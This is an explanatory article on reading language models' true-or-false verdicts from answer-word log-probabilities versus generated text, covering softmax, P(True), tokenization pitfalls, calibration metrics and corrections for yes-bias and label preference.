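# Scoring true-or-false judgements from language models by answer-word log-probabilities, compared with reading the generated text

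## How a model arrives at "True" or "False", and two ways to read its verdict

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To write a chatbot's reply, software repeatedly picks a next piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Someone who wants to know whether a model classes a statement as true can therefore read the reply, or look at the probabilities of the answer words at the point where the reply is about to begin. Answer words are words that stand for a verdict, such as "True" and "False". Their probabilities are usually given as logarithms, called log-probabilities, or "logprobs" in model providers' documentation.

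Benchmark builders have relied on such probabilities for years. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, cites the evaluation of GPT-3, which selected answers by the probability the model gave them, and lm-evaluation-harness, a common testing tool that scores hundreds of benchmarks this way. Developers also use these probabilities to guard against hallucinations, the fluent falsehoods that models produce. In a recipe from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model judges in one word whether a retrieved article contains enough information to answer a question, and the developer reads the probability of that word. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) scores the claim itself by comparing the probability of its wording after a prompt that describes factual text with the probability after a prompt that describes non-factual text.

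Some researchers want to find out what models believe, if they believe anything. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that asking a model directly cannot settle this, because the model only has to produce an answer that fits its training and probably does so without decoding any internal record of its own information. This is one reason to look at the numbers that produce the reply.

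### Tokens, logits and the softmax

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin explain in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) that most English tokens roughly match words. But a token often includes the space before the word, and the same word can have different tokens depending on capitalisation. "True", "true" and the same words with a space in front can therefore be four separate tokens, each with its own probability. Words in other languages tend to break into smaller pieces. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens.

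The probability of a verdict can be read at one position if the answer word is a single token, but if the word spans several tokens, that position gives only the probability of its first token. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) studies the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. It checked ten tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, and found that "True" and "False" were single tokens in all of them. In French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, at least one word of the translated pair spanned several tokens in eight or more of the tokenizers, so the study kept the English answer words even when the instructions were in another language.

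For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a logit, a score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For a token *i* with logit *z*,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of just four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the softmax gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

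A log-probability is the natural logarithm of such a probability. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and negative otherwise, and values closer to zero mean more probable tokens. A probability of 0.5 becomes −0.69 and a probability of 0.01 becomes −4.61. Logarithms are used partly because they simplify calculation. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. They also avoid what a University of Cambridge guide calls underflow, where a product becomes too small for the computer to store. For example, two hundred tokens with a probability of 0.01 each have a joint probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. Their summed log-probability is about −921, which the computer can store without difficulty.

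Logarithms also make it simple to compare two tokens. The softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same total, which cancels in the comparison, so the gap between two log-probabilities equals the gap between the two logits. For "all" and "the", that gap is 0.3 on either scale. The gap between "True" and "False" depends only on their two logits, regardless of how the model distributes the rest of its probability.

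### From probabilities to text

To write a reply, the software has to pick one token at a time from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same context should in principle give the same text, but Jurafsky and Martin note that this text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" comes up 44% of the time and "that" 8%. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many of them that sampling picks one often enough to produce strange sentences.

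Temperature is a dial between these two. The software divides every logit by a number τ before it applies the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it, as Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example shows:

| Token | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
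| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Changing the temperature τ changes how often lower-ranked tokens are sampled, but not the order of the ranking. Suppose a model answering a true-or-false question puts 0.7 on "True" and 0.3 on "False". Greedy decoding produces "True" every time. Sampling produces "False" in about three replies out of ten at τ = 1, and in about one out of six at τ = 0.5. A single written verdict may therefore be partly due to chance, and someone who reads only the text cannot tell whether it is.

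### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Where to look for a model's verdict depends on how developers trained the model. Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text. If the text ends in a quiz question, the model may answer it or add another quiz question, since web pages contain both. The usual remedy is to end the prompt where a verdict would naturally come next. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a prompt that asks for the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan" and ends with a colon. They then compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word.

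An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Developers commonly add preference training, in which people pick the better of two replies and the training makes replies like it more likely. A reasoning model has also been trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out its reasoning before its answer.

A chat model receives a conversation as text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a widely used software library, explains that every language model, chat-trained or not, continues a sequence of tokens. A chat template converts a conversation into that sequence, using special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends and whose turn it is. These markers differ between models, even between two that share a base model, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. The template normally ends with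 the marker that opens the model's reply. Without it, the model may continue the user's message.

The natural scored position, where one looks up the probabilities of the answer words, is right after that opening marker. A prefill can move it. This is text that the user places at the start of the reply, such as "The statement is", so that the next token has to be the answer or something close to it. Reasoning models need more care because their replies open with reasoning, so the first token after the marker doesn't indicate the verdict. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* shows that the template for Qwen3, a family of open models, can insert an empty reasoning block. The model then gives a direct answer, meaning one with no written reasoning before it.

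By default, lm-evaluation-harness puts a space between the question and the answer it scores, but it drops the space when the user turns on a chat template, according to the tool's *Chat Templates*. Because tokenizers can encode a word differently with and without a leading space, the same test may then score a different token for the same word.

### One statement, two readings

Take the statement "The city of Riga is in Latvia", an example from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. A user gives it to an instruction-tuned model and asks for a verdict of "True" or "False". The template adds its markers, the text runs through the network once (a forward pass), and out comes a distribution over the first token of the reply. It might look like this, with numbers invented for the illustration:

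| First token of the reply | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| The | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| False | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| all other tokens together | 0.01 | |

The first way to read the verdict is to compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" before the model writes anything. Here "True" has about 22 times the probability of "False", so the verdict is true.

The second way is to read the text the model generates. Under greedy decoding, the model writes "True", perhaps followed by a remark that Riga is the Latvian capital, and the reader or a small program extracts the verdict. Under sampling, one reply in 25 opens with "False", and one in 20 opens with "The" and probably continues as "The statement is true". That wording gives the same verdict as "True" a few tokens later, but a score based only on "True" and "False" in the first position doesn't count it.

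The probabilities show how strongly a model favours an answer, which the generated text can hide. Under greedy decoding, a model that gives "True" a probability of 0.55 writes the same word as one that gives it 0.99. Comparing the probabilities of two answer words also takes less computation, because it needs only one pass through the network. Katz estimates that a prompt with short written reasoning might generate 50 to 100 tokens per item, each requiring its own pass. But chatbot users see only the text, with any reasoning, second thoughts, caveats or refusal it contains, so the text is the better measure of how often a product misleads its users. Extracting a verdict from free text introduces its own errors, since an answer such as "That is broadly right, although..." is hard to classify as true or false.

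Some statements fit neither "true" nor "false". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated sentences about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A written reply can point out that there seems to be no such city. To allow for a similar answer when scoring by probability, they used a list of six numbered options and read the probability of each number: one option for true, one for false, two that together count as neither, and two that serve as sanity checks. If most of the probability fell on the sanity checks or outside the list, they counted the model as abstaining. Across 16 open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, the verdicts leaned towards a single label. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for instance, the verdict was "false" too often. Small changes to the instructions sometimes changed the results considerably, so even a number with several decimal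 places can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

A high probability doesn't guarantee that the verdict is correct either. In its recipe, OpenAI gave models an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace and asked whether the article had enough information to answer questions that it covered only in part. One question got "False" with a probability of 99.14%, and another got "True" with 99.59%. OpenAI comments that the number measures certainty in the classification, which is different from correctness.

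### Measuring how good the scores are

We need statements with known answers to measure how closely a model's certainty and correctness are related. Suppose a model gives "True" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for two true statements, and 0.7 and 0.2 for two false ones.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Pairing each true statement with each false one here gives four pairs. The true statement scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.6 and the false one scores 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

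Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. A calibrated weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days sees rain on about seventy of them. Levinstein and Herrmann plotted this agreement as calibration curves for probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Expected calibration error summarizes such a curve in one number. Items are grouped into bins by stated probability, and the error is the average gap between the mean stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of items. If a model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 on ten statements, seven of which are true, and 0.6 on ten others, six of which are true, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the error is 0.1.

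The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. The four statements above give a score of (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.175. A model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

These measures can give very different results for the same model, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the four probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.97 for the true statements and 0.98 and 0.96 for the false ones, their order is unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.75. But the Brier score rises to 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant probability of 0.5 would give. Conversely, on a set where half the statements are true, that constant 0.5 has a calibration error of zero but cannot distinguish true statements from false ones.

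## Turning answer-word probabilities into a truth score

All of these measures require one number per statement, whereas a forward pass produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Reducing these probabilities to one number takes only a few lines of code, but small choices in that code can noticeably change the results.

### The procedure

The prompt has to make a verdict the natural next thing to write. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of how networks compensate when researchers disable parts of them, uses a prompt that begins "Given the following statement, answer if it is True or False", then gives the statement and ends with "Answer:". The study scores the answer words right after that colon, using instruction-tuned models without a chat template. With a template, researchers usually ask for a one-word reply and read the probabilities where that reply starts. Liu,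 Ding and colleagues (2026) did this in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, where four open models classified patients' diabetes risk as HIGH or LOW.

Next, the researcher lists the tokens that count as each verdict. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* lists five forms of each word: "true" and "True" with and without a leading space, and "TRUE" with one. It drops any form that a model's tokenizer splits, because a split form has no single logit at the scored position. Only one token can come next, so the probabilities of the different forms simply add up. For a prompt *x*, with *T* the list of True-forms and *F* the list of False-forms, the totals are

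$$q_T = \sum_{v \in T} p(v \mid x), \qquad q_F = \sum_{v \in F} p(v \mid x)$$

Three quantities follow from them:

$$\text{truth score} = \ln q_T - \ln q_F$$

$$\text{renormalised score} = \frac{q_T}{q_T + q_F}$$

$$\text{option mass} = q_T + q_F$$

Suppose a model gives these probabilities at the scored position, with ␣ marking a leading space. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
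| ␣True | 0.40 |
| True | 0.20 |
| ␣true | 0.12 |
| ␣False | 0.16 |
| False | 0.01 |
| ␣false | 0.01 |
| everything else | 0.10 |

The True-forms add up to 0.72 and the False-forms to 0.18. The truth score is ln(0.72/0.18) = ln 4 = 1.39, the renormalised score is 0.72/0.90 = 0.80, and the option mass is 0.90.

The truth score, also called the log-odds, is zero when the two verdicts are equally probable, positive when "true" is more probable and negative when "false" is. The renormalised score puts the same comparison on a scale from 0 to 1, so both scores always rank statements in the same order. The truth score makes differences at the extremes easier to see. Renormalised scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 look almost identical, but the corresponding truth scores are 6.9 and 9.2.

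The option mass can't be recovered from either number. Totals of 0.0072 and 0.0018 would also give a truth score of 1.39, even though the model would almost never write either word. The option mass is therefore worth recording alongside the score, since a low value suggests that the model was about to write something else. Liu and colleagues found an option mass of at least 0.98 in every forward pass, so renormalising could change a probability in their data by no more than 0.02.

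In other data, renormalising matters a great deal. Suppose a true statement gets 0.45 for "True" and 0.05 for "False", because half the probability goes to openings such as "The", while a false statement gets 0.50 for each word. The raw probability of "True" ranks the false statement higher. The renormalised scores, 0.90 for the true statement and 0.50 for the false one, rank them correctly. *Truth in Contrast* compared the two scores on true and false statements in eight languages. In English, the raw probability of "True" had an AUROC of 0.618 and the renormalised score had 0.744. Averaged over the eight languages, the figures were 0.591 and 0.694.

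*alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a contest entry that checks statements against images, adds up the probabilities of the forms on each side. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* uses only the largest logit on each side. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* averages the logits on each side, so that scores stay comparable between models whose tokenizers keep different numbers of forms. In the worked example, the sum gives a truth score of 1.39, the largest logit gives 0.92 and the average gives 2.13. The average is so high because two rare False-forms, at 0.01 each, lower the False side's average, even though they hardly affect what the model would write. If one form is common and the others are very rare, averaging can even reverse the verdict. The sum is the right choice for measuring how probable each verdict is.

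These calculations assume access to the whole distribution. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek returned only the 20 most probable tokens in late 2025, and the study assigned the remaining probability to a token called "other". If no False-form is among the returned tokens, each one's probability is unknown but can't exceed that of the least probable token returned, so the truth score has a lower bound but no exact value. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) used the top five tokens. Where valid answers covered less than 0.90 of the probability, it excluded the data from analyses that needed the full distribution.

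### P(True)

The best-known score of this kind is P(True), which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) to test whether a model can judge its own answers. Ordinary multiple-choice tests can't show this, because a model can pick the best of four options without rating any of them as correct. The researchers first tried replacing the last option with "none of the above", but accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely. So they asked the model about one answer at a time.

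The P(True) prompt contains a question, such as who the first US president was, and the line "Proposed Answer: George Washington". It then asks "Is the proposed answer:", lists "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends with "The proposed answer is:". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option (A).

The team tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. One test used multiple-choice tasks from BIG Bench, a large collection of language tasks. For each question, they asked the models to judge the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one separately. The largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

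In the main test, which was harder, the models judged their own answers to trivia questions, missing-word puzzles, arithmetic, school maths problems and programming tasks. With a generic prompt, P(True) was badly calibrated and typically close to 50%, although the largest model's scores clearly separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Providing twenty solved examples from the same task improved calibration much more than AUROC. With these examples, answers that scored above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

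Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are hard for it to judge because they lie close to the boundary between what it rates as correct and incorrect. In line with this, models of every size were better at classifying answers from smaller models. The researchers also showed the model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was correct. For example, a prompt about the third US president listed Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each, then asked whether James Monroe was right. This improved results considerably on short-answer tasks, but less on maths problems and programming, which need long answers.

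In a quick experiment, a model that had undergone preference training was very poorly calibrated on several tests. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this. When each answer word is a single token, this divides the truth score by 2.5 and leaves the order of the statements unchanged. For example, a score of 1.39 becomes 0.55, and the renormalised score falls from 0.80 to 0.64. The same work also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before seeing any proposed answer, but that estimate came from an extra output added to the network, not from answer words.

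These results come from 2022 models, so the calibration of recent models needs to be tested separately. The name P(True) also now refers to more than one calculation. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* compares the words "True" and "False" instead of two letters. *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.p_true*, from the LM-Polygraph library of uncertainty measures, shows the lettered options but documents its score as the log-probability of "True". Two published P(True) figures are therefore comparable only if both the prompt and the scored tokens match.

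### Choosing the answer words

"True" and "False" suit statements, and "Yes" and "No" suit questions. *HealthContradict* (2025), a biomedical benchmark, applies the softmax to only the logits of YES and NO, which gives the renormalised score with one token for each answer.

Single-letter answers avoid most problems with capitalization and with words that split into several tokens. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses U for unsafe and S for safe, after checking that each letter is one token in every tokenizer it uses. Kadavath and colleagues expected lettered options to help calibration because each letter is a single token, and they found poorer calibration when models had to write out the whole answer. They also stress that the model must see the options before it chooses, because otherwise the probability is split between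 equivalent answers such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

When letters stand for the answers, the model has to use the prompt's list of options to match each letter to its meaning. A weak model may fail at this even when it would have answered correctly in plain words. Models can also favour a particular letter or word regardless of the statement, and switching labels only replaces one such bias with another.

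A different layout puts several statements in one prompt. In *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, the model is given an image and three statements and told that exactly one fits the image. It answers with the number of the statement it picks. This lets the model compare the statements directly, but each statement's score is relative to the other two, so it can't be used to judge a claim on its own.

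Some verdicts don't fit into one token. If a tokenizer splits "incorrect" into "in" and "correct", the probability of the first token also includes replies that begin "in fact". Multiplying the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first gives the probability of the whole word. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* does this for numbers, so "23" gets the probability of "2" times that of "3" after "2". It counts a bare "2" only if the reply ends there, since otherwise the probability of "2" would include that of "20".

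Ding (2026), in *JET*, describes a program that chooses among any fixed set of answers in this way. It adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, converts the sums back to probabilities and divides each by the total for all the candidates. In Ding's example, answers with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 receive scores of 0.75 and 0.25. The option mass is only 0.08, but readers can't tell this from the scores. The scores also depend on which other candidates are included. Adding a third with a probability of 0.02 would reduce the 0.75 to 0.60 without any change in the model.

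Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the probability by another factor below 1. Length normalisation compensates by dividing the summed log-probability by the number of tokens, but it can easily overcorrect. Suppose one answer word is a single token with a probability of 0.50, and another has two tokens with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.99. The second word has a probability of only 0.297, but its average log-probability is −0.61, against −0.69 for the first, so length normalisation ranks the less probable word higher. This happens because the last part of a word is often almost certain given the first part, which raises the average.

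*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found this effect in a study of grammar. After the early stages of training, two-token singular verbs always had a higher average log-probability than their one-token plurals. With longer answers, averaging per token sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) tested the largest GPT-3 model on HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the right continuation of a text. Averaging raised its accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2%. On a set of easy school science questions, averaging lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 67.0%. For a true-or-false verdict, it is simplest to choose answer words that are single tokens, which makes averaging unnecessary.

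### The space before the answer

A trailing space after "Answer:" in the prompt is invisible on the page, but it changes which token is scored. The text "Answer: A" normally ends in the single token "␣A", which includes the space. If the prompt already contains the space, the model has to continue with the token "A", without the space.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the two conventions on 15 models. Their main test was MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from 57 fields. Some of the accuracies, in percent, were:

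| Model | Space in the prompt | Space in the answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 60.28 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82 | 74.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 |

Accuracy was higher for all 15 models when the space was part of the answer token, and the gain was statistically significant for 13 of them. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct ranked first under one convention and Qwen 2.5 72B under the other. Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 percentage points on one of five further benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of convention affected MMLU more than shuffling the answer options did.

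Calibration usually improved too. The expected calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 2.58 to 0.50 percentage points, although that of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rose from 3.91 to 4.87. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning first, its accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conventions (69.64% and 70.11%). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think the answer is easier to extract after the reasoning, so the space matters less.

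The tests used lettered options, so the size of the effect may be different for "True" and "False", though the mechanism is the same. Adding the probabilities of the forms with and without a leading space captures whichever form is more likely, but a stray space at the end of the prompt still leaves the model predicting from an unusual context. It is safest to end the prompt at the colon and include the forms with a leading space in the list.

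### Scoring the statement itself

Another method omits the question and adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the statement's own tokens. The idea is that a model trained on largely accurate text should give true sentences a higher probability than false ones. This method requires no answer words and no ability to follow instructions, so it suits base models. In *Truth in Contrast*, the statement's log-likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.725 in English, not far below the renormalised score's 0.744. Across all eight languages, it averaged 0.644, compared with 0.694 for the renormalised score.

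The method can fail because a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as rare names, odd phrasing or length. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a question about the most populous nation in North America. When the options were "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 gave the correct answer, "USA", the higher probability. When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", GPT-3 gave the higher probability to "Canada", which is wrong but a much more common string.

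They call the underlying problem surface form competition. A model's probabilities over all possible strings sum to 1, so different ways of expressing the same idea take probability from each other. In another of their examples, someone wants to submerge himself in water and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". The model gives most of the probability for that idea to "Bathtub", which is not among the options, so a wrong option with fewer synonyms can score higher than the correct answer.

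The effect can be large. For the opening "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave the ending "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and a version with 3:30 about −20. This makes the second roughly 55 times less probable, although both explain the closure equally well. When the researchers put the reason first and scored "the bar closed" after it, both versions scored about −12. The scored words were now the same, so their rarity no longer made a difference.

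Most datasets can't be turned around like this, so Holtzman and colleagues correct for rarity by division. They divide the probability of an answer *y* after the full question *x* by its probability after a short neutral phrase from the same kind of task:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

In the bar example, the neutral phrase is "because". A rare answer has a low probability after both the question and the neutral phrase, and the ratio shows how much the question raises that probability. With the largest GPT-3 model, scoring by this ratio raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on HellaSwag from 57.6% to 53.5%. The experiments used only GPT-2 and GPT-3, but competition between wordings affects any model that distributes probability over strings.

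*Truth in Contrast* removes the influence of wording in a similar way, by comparing how probable a claim is after a factual prompt and after a non-factual one. A rare name makes the claim less probable after both prompts, so its effect largely cancels. Averaged over five pairs of prompts, this contrast raised the English AUROC from 0.725 to 0.778, above that of the renormalised score. Over eight languages, the two methods were practically level at 0.689 and 0.694.

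The truth score avoids most of this trouble because it always compares the same two words. If "True" is a more common word than "False", every statement's score rises by a roughly similar amount. This preserves the ranking of the statements, but the dividing line between true and false may no longer be at zero.

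## Comparing prompts that contain true and false statements

Suppose a model gives three true statements truth scores of 3.0, 2.2 and 1.6, and gives false versions of the same statements 1.2, 0.7 and 0.3. All six scores are above zero, so counting every positive score as "true" gets three statements right and three wrong, which is no better than guessing. But every true statement scores higher than every false one, so the AUROC is 1, and a threshold between 1.2 and 1.6 would classify all six correctly.

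This model has a yes-bias, a tendency to favour "true" or "yes" regardless of the statement, so a single score means little. The false statement here has a score of 1.2, which makes "True" about 3.3 times as probable as "False" and, on its own, would look like a fairly confident verdict that the statement is true.

A bias towards answering "yes" can also be mistaken for knowledge. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* includes a set of medical questions answered with "yes", "no" or "maybe", where "yes" is correct disproportionately often. Many models leaned towards "yes" or "maybe", which raised their scores. Newer models tended to have a weaker yes-bias, so they scored lower on this set.

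To see what each remedy can fix, it helps to split the truth score of a statement *x* into parts:

$$s(x) = e(x) + b + u(x)$$

The term *e(x)* depends on whether the statement is true, *b* is an offset that the prompt and answer words add to every statement's score, and *u(x)* is the contribution of the statement's topic and wording. Real biases may not simply add together, but separating them this way shows why a method can remove one bias and leave another.

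### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, deals with the same problem in human observers. It measures sensitivity, meaning how well someone tells signal from noise, separately from response bias, meaning how readily they say "yes". For example, a radar operator who reports an aircraft at every flicker misses none but raises many false alarms. A more cautious operator with equally good eyesight raises fewer false alarms but misses more aircraft.

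The calculation needs two rates. For true-or-false judgements, the hit rate *H* is the share of true statements that the model calls true, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of false statements that it calls true. If *z* converts a rate into the matching point on a standard normal curve, sensitivity *d′* and response bias *c* are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

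Sensitivity is zero when the model answers "true" equally often to true and false statements. A negative *c* means a lean towards "true". In the opening example, the same model answers "true" to every statement when the threshold is zero, but only to the true statements when the threshold is 1.4.

Real data show why the separation matters. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether sentences were grammatically correct. They used 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, covering eight points of English grammar, and gave each sentence to each model ten times. Overall, 74.7% of the answers were "yes", and no model beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Because the set is balanced, the published accuracies and shares of "yes" answers are enough to work out the other columns:

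| Model | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| davinci3 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.64 | −1.30 |
| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.45 | −0.69 |

The model davinci3 had the lowest accuracy but, on this calculation, the highest sensitivity. The differences in sensitivity are small, and the formulas assume that scores for both groups of sentences are normally distributed with equal spread. The differences in response bias are much larger. Without its bias towards answering "yes", davinci3 would reach an accuracy of about 63%, so the bias accounts for only part of its poor result.

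Random sampling had hidden some of the bias toward "yes". When Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%.

### Thresholds, rankings and pairs

The simplest remedy is to move the dividing line. Instead of calling a statement true when its score is above zero, one calls it true when

$$s(x) > \theta$$

With θ at 1.4, the model in the opening example gets all six statements right. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case in which GPT-3 classified film reviews as positive or negative. One prompt raised the probability of "Positive" for nearly every review, so the usual cut-off of 0.50 produced many false positives. A cut-off of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy.

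Moving the threshold cancels the offset *b*, but choosing the new threshold requires statements with known answers, and these should be different from the ones used to report the accuracy. If we know that half the statements are true, we can use the median score as the threshold without labelling individual statements. In the opening example the median is also 1.4.

A threshold chosen for one prompt may not suit another. Zhao and colleagues put four labelled reviews at the start of a prompt and changed only their order. The accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%. When three positive reviews were followed by a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, apparently because the last label influenced it most.

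AUROC needs no threshold. With *m* true statements and *n* false ones,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[s(x_i^{\text{true}}) > s(x_j^{\text{false}})\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the comparison holds and 0 if it doesn't, and a tie counts one half. An offset that raises every score equally drops out. The contribution of topic and wording does not. Suppose a true statement about geography scores 3.0 and its false version 2.0, while a true statement about chemistry scores 1.0 and its false version 0. The model orders both pairs correctly, but the false geography statement beats the true chemistry statement. The AUROC is 0.75, and no threshold classifies all four statements correctly.

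Matched pairs remove this problem as well. Each true statement meets only its own false version, which differs in a single detail:

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[s(x_i^{\text{true}}) > s(x_i^{\text{false}})\big]$$

This cancels *b* and the part of *u(x)* that the two versions share, such as the effect of a rare name or an unusual topic. It doesn't cancel any effect of the detail that differs between them. Someone also has to write the pairs, so this is a way of testing a model and can't by itself settle whether a new statement is true.

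Comparing pair accuracy with AUROC helps to diagnose a bias. If both are high but accuracy at a threshold of zero is poor, the bias is similar for every statement and a better threshold will fix it. If pair accuracy is high but AUROC is low, the bias varies from statement to statement, so no single threshold will fix it.

### Swapping the labels and reversing the question

Some biases concern the answer words themselves. When a prompt lists "A. True" and "B. False", a model may favour the letter A. Swapping the labels exposes this. Let $s_1$ be the truth score when A means true and $s_2$ the truth score when B means true. If the preference adds *a* to the first score and takes *a* from the second, then

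$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2}, \qquad a = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{2}$$

Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, measured how much this matters. They kept each statement fixed, swapped the meanings of A and B, and recorded the change in the renormalised probability of the same verdict. The average size of the change was as follows:

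| Model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0 |

For Mistral and Llama, a shift this large can easily change the judgement of a borderline statement. Suppose a statement gets a probability of 0.80 for true under one labelling and 0.57 under the other. The truth scores are 1.39 and 0.28, and their average of 0.83 gives a corrected probability of 0.70. The preference for the letter raises one score and lowers the other by 0.55 relative to that average.

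These figures are averages of absolute changes, so they include shifts in both directions and don't show that a model always prefers the same letter. They also don't distinguish a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first option, because A was listed first under both labellings. Averaging the scores from the two labellings cancels both preferences.

Plaud and colleagues chose the labelling at random for each question. This needs only one forward pass per question and prevents a letter preference from systematically favouring "true" or "false" across a dataset. The preference still affects each individual score, so anyone ranking statements or using a single score should run both labellings.

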